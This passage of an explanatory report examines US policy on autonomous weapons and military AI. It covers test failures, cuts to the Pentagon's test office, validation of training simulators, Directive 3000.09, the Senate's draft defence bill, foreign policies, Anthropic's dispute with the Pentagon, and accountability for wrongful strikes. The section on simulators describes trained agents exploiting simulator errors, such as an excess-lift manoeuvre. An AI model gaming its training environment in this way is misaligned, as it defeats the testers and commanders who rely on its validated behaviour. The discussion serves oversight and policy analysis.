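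Recent trials suggest that testers should examine more than the network. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In a test a few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters' sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers. Testing the network on a set of pictures would not have revealed these problems, even if it had scored perfectly. The manual does require tests of the AI together with the rest of the system and its users, and the Navy found these faults in trials rather than in a war.

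### A smaller test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently judges whether weapons work. The armed services run most of the tests, and this office checks their plans and results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop any work the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. He said an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated that the changes would save 300 million dollars a year.

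GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, lists 89 authorised civilian posts in the office's main units before the order, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 posts before the cuts, 106 of them filled, so the two counts probably cover different sets of jobs. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reports that the Pentagon also ended all the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses was doing for the office.

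The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons according to GAO. But there are now almost four programmes for each of the office's 45 posts, up from three. GAO (2026) acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes.

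In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 weapons programmes on a route meant to field new equipment quickly, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

None of these figures shows that a faulty weapon got through testing, and a smaller office might still catch the worst problems. But the cuts came just as the Pentagon planned to buy far more autonomous weapons. Software that changes every few weeks needs more testing than a gun that stays the same for decades. Hegseth's case for speed would be stronger if he had moved the experts to faster kinds of testing.

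### Must anyone validate the simulated world?

A policy that learned in a simulator may have learned the simulator's mistakes. Tran points out that Manual 5000.101 does not address whether the simulation a system trained in is trustworthy, though other US military rules may require someone to check.

A more general rule, Instruction 5000.61 (DoD, 2024), already requires validation of models and simulations "used to support DoD processes, products, and decisions". Validation here means finding out how accurately a simulation represents the real world for a specific purpose. An official must then accredit the simulation for that purpose. A simulator used to train a weapon's software surely supports a product, so on a plain reading the instruction covers it.

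The instruction gives little detail on how good the simulator must be. It lets officials tailor the effort to the risk, and its examples of a simulation's purpose include decisions about fielding equipment but not the training of AI. Manual 5000.102 (DoD, 2024) requires comparisons with live data and statistical estimates of the simulator's uncertainty, but only when a simulation supplies official test results in place of live ones. A developer could therefore train an agent in one simulator and test it in another, and only the second would have to meet the manual's requirements.

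That gap matters because training leads agents to exploit a simulator's mistakes. Suppose a simulator is accurate in 99 per cent of situations but gives a jet too much lift in very tight, slow turns. A comparison at randomly chosen points would show few errors. But if the extra lift helps the agent win simulated fights, training will favour policies that use it, and the finished agent may try that turn in every fight. Engineers would have to repeat the comparison after training, in the situations the agent reaches. DoD gave a related warning in a 2016 memo, calling it "extremely dangerous" to rely on simulation results outside the conditions in which they had been validated.

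Testing only the finished system is reasonable for failures common enough to appear in tests. Examiners assess human pilots this way, even though pilots also train in imperfect simulators. Under the 3/N rule, however, tests will probably miss rare failures, and knowing where the simulator is wrong would at least help testers decide where to look.

A strict demand for accuracy could also do harm by ruling out domain randomisation, the deliberate variation of simulator settings that prepared the Delft racing drone for real flight. A sensible rule would require evidence that the range of simulated conditions includes the real ones. Engineers can get that evidence for a drone's motors by measuring them on a bench, but for an enemy's missile they depend on intelligence. Instruction 5000.61 gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately.

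## Who sets the limits and who answers for the outcome

The Pentagon writes its own rules for autonomous weapons and decides which weapons meet them. But Congress can overrule it by passing a law, and in 2026 one supplier tried to set limits of its own.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09 "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Michael Horowitz told reporters, including Breaking Defense, when the current version came out in January 2023. Horowitz ran the office responsible for the directive and later co-wrote the studies of automation bias. The directive requires three senior officials to review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary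 for acquisition replacing the one for research.

According to the Department of Defense text, the officials must verify before a weapon enters service that, among other things:

- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
- testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in ways nobody intended;
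- someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail;
- lawyers have completed a review.

At the earlier stage they also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends and, if it can't, will stop or ask for new orders. This resembles the ICRC's limits on time and area, but here the commander sets the limits.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and some defences that a person supervises and can stop. The table applies the rules to weapons from earlier in the debate.

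| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A missile that steers itself to an aircraft the pilot chose | No, it is semi-autonomous |
| A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles, with someone able to stop it | No, it is a supervised defence of a crewed ship |
| A laser that shoots down drones over a base, with someone able to stop it | No, for the same reason |
| A supervised gun that fires by itself at people attacking the base | Yes, because the exemption covers only attacks on equipment |
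| A munition that searches for any tank of a certain model | Yes |
| An interceptor in space that fires before anyone could veto the shot | Probably, because nobody could supervise it |

Like the ICRC, the Pentagon is stricter about weapons that pick out people than about those that pick out objects. The ICRC would ban weapons that pick out people, but under the Pentagon's directive three officials can approve them.

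The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or set an end date for the waiver. But the waiver does not cover testing or the requirement to design the weapon so that people can exercise judgement.

A weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures become substantially different from what the officials approved. Depending on how "substantially" is interpreted, a drone whose makers retrain its target recognition every few weeks might need a new approval each time or none for years.

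### What "appropriate levels" leaves open

The directive's glossary defines a semi-autonomous weapon in detail but does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Tan, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The phrase does not specify when a person must exercise judgment. It could be when engineers choose what the software will recognise, when an officer launches the weapon, or just before it fires. The phrase also leaves open how much that person must know and how long they must spend, and an officer could not learn from the directive whether twenty seconds on a proposed target is enough.

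The requirement for an "appropriate" level of human judgement is vague for a good reason. A rule that required five minutes of thought would disable a ship's last defence against missiles, yet be too lenient for a strike on a building that could wait a day. But the vagueness also makes the standard hard to break. If a strike goes wrong, the officers involved can nearly always say that the level of judgement seemed appropriate at the time.

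The text also doesn't specify how many mistakes are acceptable. It requires weapons to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no figure. No committee has agreed on how to weigh a missed attacker against a mistaken shot, and under this text three officials can decide that privately for each weapon.

The directive expressly provides for weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, but officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. One told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may be true of American practice. Tan knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive autonomous weapon of this kind, and of no official statement that it has not.

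### An overdue revision and a dispute over scope

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update that the White House memorandum required by 3 September 2026, so the 2023 text is still the public policy. The memorandum calls for a policy that respects the chain of command and for an annual review. It does not specify whether the requirement for human judgment should stay.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, fears that the Pentagon will move too fast and that taking people out of the decision will make it easier to go to war. He wrote to Hegseth asking what the update would consider, and had received no answer when NOTUS spoke to him. Horowitz is less worried because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. He is right that armies want reliable weapons, but a weapon that reliably destroys its target can still be used with little care for other people nearby.

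People who want the directive changed disagree about what it should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, the CSIS paper, would count the software that links sensors to weapons as part of a weapon system, which would bring Maven under the directive. Tan would keep the existing categories and tighten their wording. In his example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a "specific target group" that a person selected, so the drones are semi-autonomous. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person has chosen those targets.

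Tan's ambiguity matters because semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. A broad reading of "group" would let a force search widely for tanks without asking the three officials. A time limit would prevent much of this by keeping the search area small. After 20 minutes, tanks driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the scouts saw them, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After two minutes, the area would be only about 3 square kilometres.

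CSIS has identified the larger omission, since software like Maven influences far more strikes than any autonomous drone the United States is known to have. But its proposal might change less than it seems to, because Maven would probably count as semi-autonomous and still avoid the senior review as long as a person approves each target. It would have to meet the directive's general requirements for realistic testing and for displays that trained operators can readily understand. These requirements are worth having, but they might not have caught an old database entry that listed a school as a naval base.

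Tan also doubts that the current categories suit AI agents that plan an operation and offer commanders a choice of actions. The missile may then have no autonomy, even though software has already narrowed the commander's options.

### What Congress may put into law

A directive is easy to change, because the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking anyone outside the government. A law is not, so some senators want to write human responsibility into the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its main provisions. The draft would:

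- require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force";
- require ways for people to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control;
- require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- write the directive's review process into law;
- create a store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
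- forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It does not forbid using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

The text largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also includes parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who aimed to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*.

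NOTUS objects that the bill never says what human judgment would look like. The bill doesn't say how much attention a person must give, but it does specify what the equipment must allow a person to do, and an inspector could check for a stop button or a log. The requirement for manual control could be hard to apply where radio signals are jammed. If read strictly, it might rule out a drone that can keep flying towards its target after losing its radio link, and that ability is the main reason armies want autonomy. A looser reading would accept a control that works only until the jamming starts.

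The draft requires the Pentagon's test office to ensure that these weapons work against adaptive enemies. The office has already lost staff, and the administration's 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, which could leave too few people to do the testing required by law.

None of this was law by early December. The House passed its own version of the bill on 22 July, and the Senate committee's leaders released a negotiated text on 8 December, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). The negotiators may have changed the June wording, and both chambers still had to pass the result. Horowitz, who wrote much of the current policy, thinks Congress "could make a difference" by putting the human role in decisions about force into law.

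### British, NATO and Chinese wordings

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry says this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set before the weapon starts. Either would also satisfy the American standard. The main difference is that Britain presents weapons without such involvement as unacceptable, while the Pentagon's directive describes what a weapon must allow people to do.

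NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The first phrase is almost identical to one in the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles. Because that phrase covers all military AI, including software that schedules repairs, it gives little guidance about weapons.

China's proposal may restrict autonomous weapons the least, although its wording sounds the strictest. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as those that are lethal, run without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon must have all five features to be banned, and few armies would want one that did. A drone that searches for soldiers by itself but can be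 switched off would fall outside the ban. China calls other autonomous weapons acceptable if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. If China applied that last condition, it could still be hard to meet when communications are jammed.

All these governments can therefore endorse human control while building weapons that choose their own targets. They come closest to a firm rule on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

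### Whether a supplier may limit military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about whether Claude was reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It was also about the company's ban on customers using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that AI can assemble scattered data about a person into a detailed picture of their life, and that the law had not caught up with this capability.

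The Pentagon answered that Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, and that commanders should not need a company's permission to act lawfully. It gave Anthropic an ultimatum and said it might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, Associated Press). The Pentagon also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut the company out of defence work. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the Pentagon was treating Claude as essential to national security and Anthropic as a danger to it.

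On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day. The war with Iran began the next morning, and US forces reportedly still used Claude inside Maven. This supports both sides to some extent, because the Pentagon had good reason to worry about depending on a supplier it could not control, but it was relying in combat on a product it had just called a risk.

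Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used more than one law, and the early rulings differed. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label imposed under a separate law while the case continued. It gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses.

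Both decisions concerned temporary relief, and neither gave a supplier the right to have its limits accepted. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude, but she questioned whether it could also try to punish the company for refusing.

The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, the policy stops a company from withdrawing a deployed model even if the company has safety concerns.

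There is a good case for much of this. A soldier should not lose a tool in the middle of a mission because a company's board decides to withdraw it. The rule on changes also addresses a testing problem, since if a supplier quietly alters a model, the military is no longer using the one it tested. The drawback is that a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can warn the government but cannot stop the system.

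The memorandum is less clear about limits that both sides accept before signing. A contract term that forbids certain uses does not disable anything by technical means. But if a model's maker has trained it to refuse some requests, that might count as preventing use. Agencies could also treat a company that keeps insisting on limits as acting against the policy.

Even without the memorandum, a supplier's limits are a weak safeguard. They bind only its own product, and the memorandum tells agencies to buy from several companies, so a refusal may change which model the military uses without changing what the military does. Voters also cannot remove a company's directors. But a supplier knows its product's weaknesses better than most customers do, which is a reason to make it disclose them, whoever makes the final decision.

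### Can anyone fairly be blamed?

US officials reply to most of these worries that a person always remains responsible. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that the operator and the commanders above them answer for any unlawful use of AI, and that the software does not. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued in 2007, in a paper called *Killer Robots*, that this can be unfair. His argument runs as follows:

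1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for wrongful deaths.
2. The programmers cannot, if they warned users of the weapon's limits and could not predict its choices.
3. The commander cannot, if the weapon's choice did not follow from the orders.
4. The machine cannot, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore nobody can fairly answer for these deaths, and armies should not use such weapons.

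Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for an officer to control but is too young to be blamed.

The usual view is that the commander answers for the decision to use an autonomous weapon. The stronger argument for this view is based on the commander's own duty to take precautions before an attack. Lawyers often call the commander's accountability "command responsibility", but the legal doctrine of that name applies poorly to autonomous weapons. It makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, and software cannot commit a crime.

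Suppose tests show that a weapon picks a wrong target on 2 per cent of its flights, and a commander launches it 100 times. Nobody can predict which flights will go wrong, but the commander can expect about two mistakes, with an 87 per cent chance of at least one. It seems fair to hold the commander responsible for accepting that risk, much as a company is responsible for a machine it knows will injure some of its workers. Sparrow's third step is therefore too quick, because being unable to predict a particular choice does not excuse someone who could predict the rate.

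His argument is stronger when nobody knows the rate, for instance because the enemy has changed its disguises since the tests. A commander who launches anyway may be reckless, but is harder to blame if senior officials have given assurances that the weapon works. A war crime generally requires intent, or at least recklessness, so an honest mistake may leave nobody to prosecute, as is also true with ordinary weapons. A state can still admit fault, pay compensation and dismiss those who were careless.

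People often get blamed when these systems fail, but not always the right people. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish studied accidents including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operators, who had only limited control over a complex automated system. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A handful of cases is too few to establish how often this happens, but keeping a person in the loop clearly creates someone to blame, even if that person could not have prevented the mistake.

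### The Tornado as a test

A Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado in 2003. Looking only at the decision to fire would have put the blame on the crew, but the British board of inquiry also found fault with the criteria for recognising missiles, the training and the missing communications equipment.

Even if the battery had fired by itself, the board's findings suggest that somebody could fairly have answered for the two deaths, contrary to Sparrow's account. People had written the criteria, designed the training and put the battery into service without its full communications. They may have had good reasons, with Iraqi missiles expected at any moment, but they would still have shared responsibility.

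Responsibility would be less clear if a neural network had misidentified the jet. Nobody would have written the criteria, and the engineers could say that the network had passed its tests. Investigators could still ask who chose the training data, who decided that the tests were sufficient and who approved the weapon for airspace full of friendly jets. The senior review could help, because named officials have to approve the weapon twice, but supervised missile defences like Patriot are generally exempt from it.

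In *We Shot the Wrong People*, former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos (2026) describes authorising fire in Afghanistan in 2009 after intercepted radio messages, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. The fire hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He thinks that software which flagged contradictions might have helped, but that a person must make the decision in close ground combat. His story illustrates that a person can accept responsibility for a mistake that was only partly their own, which a machine cannot do. It is not evidence that people choose targets more accurately than machines, since he chose wrongly with good information.

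Responsibility for a mistake is rarely this clear. To determine who is responsible for a strike that software helped to plan, investigators need to know what the software recommended, what data it used and what the people involved saw. The Senate committee's requirement to record target data and logic would preserve much of that evidence, but whether to publish it is a separate decision. The Pentagon has had the findings on the Minab school since April, and nobody outside the government can yet judge whether the right people are being held responsible.
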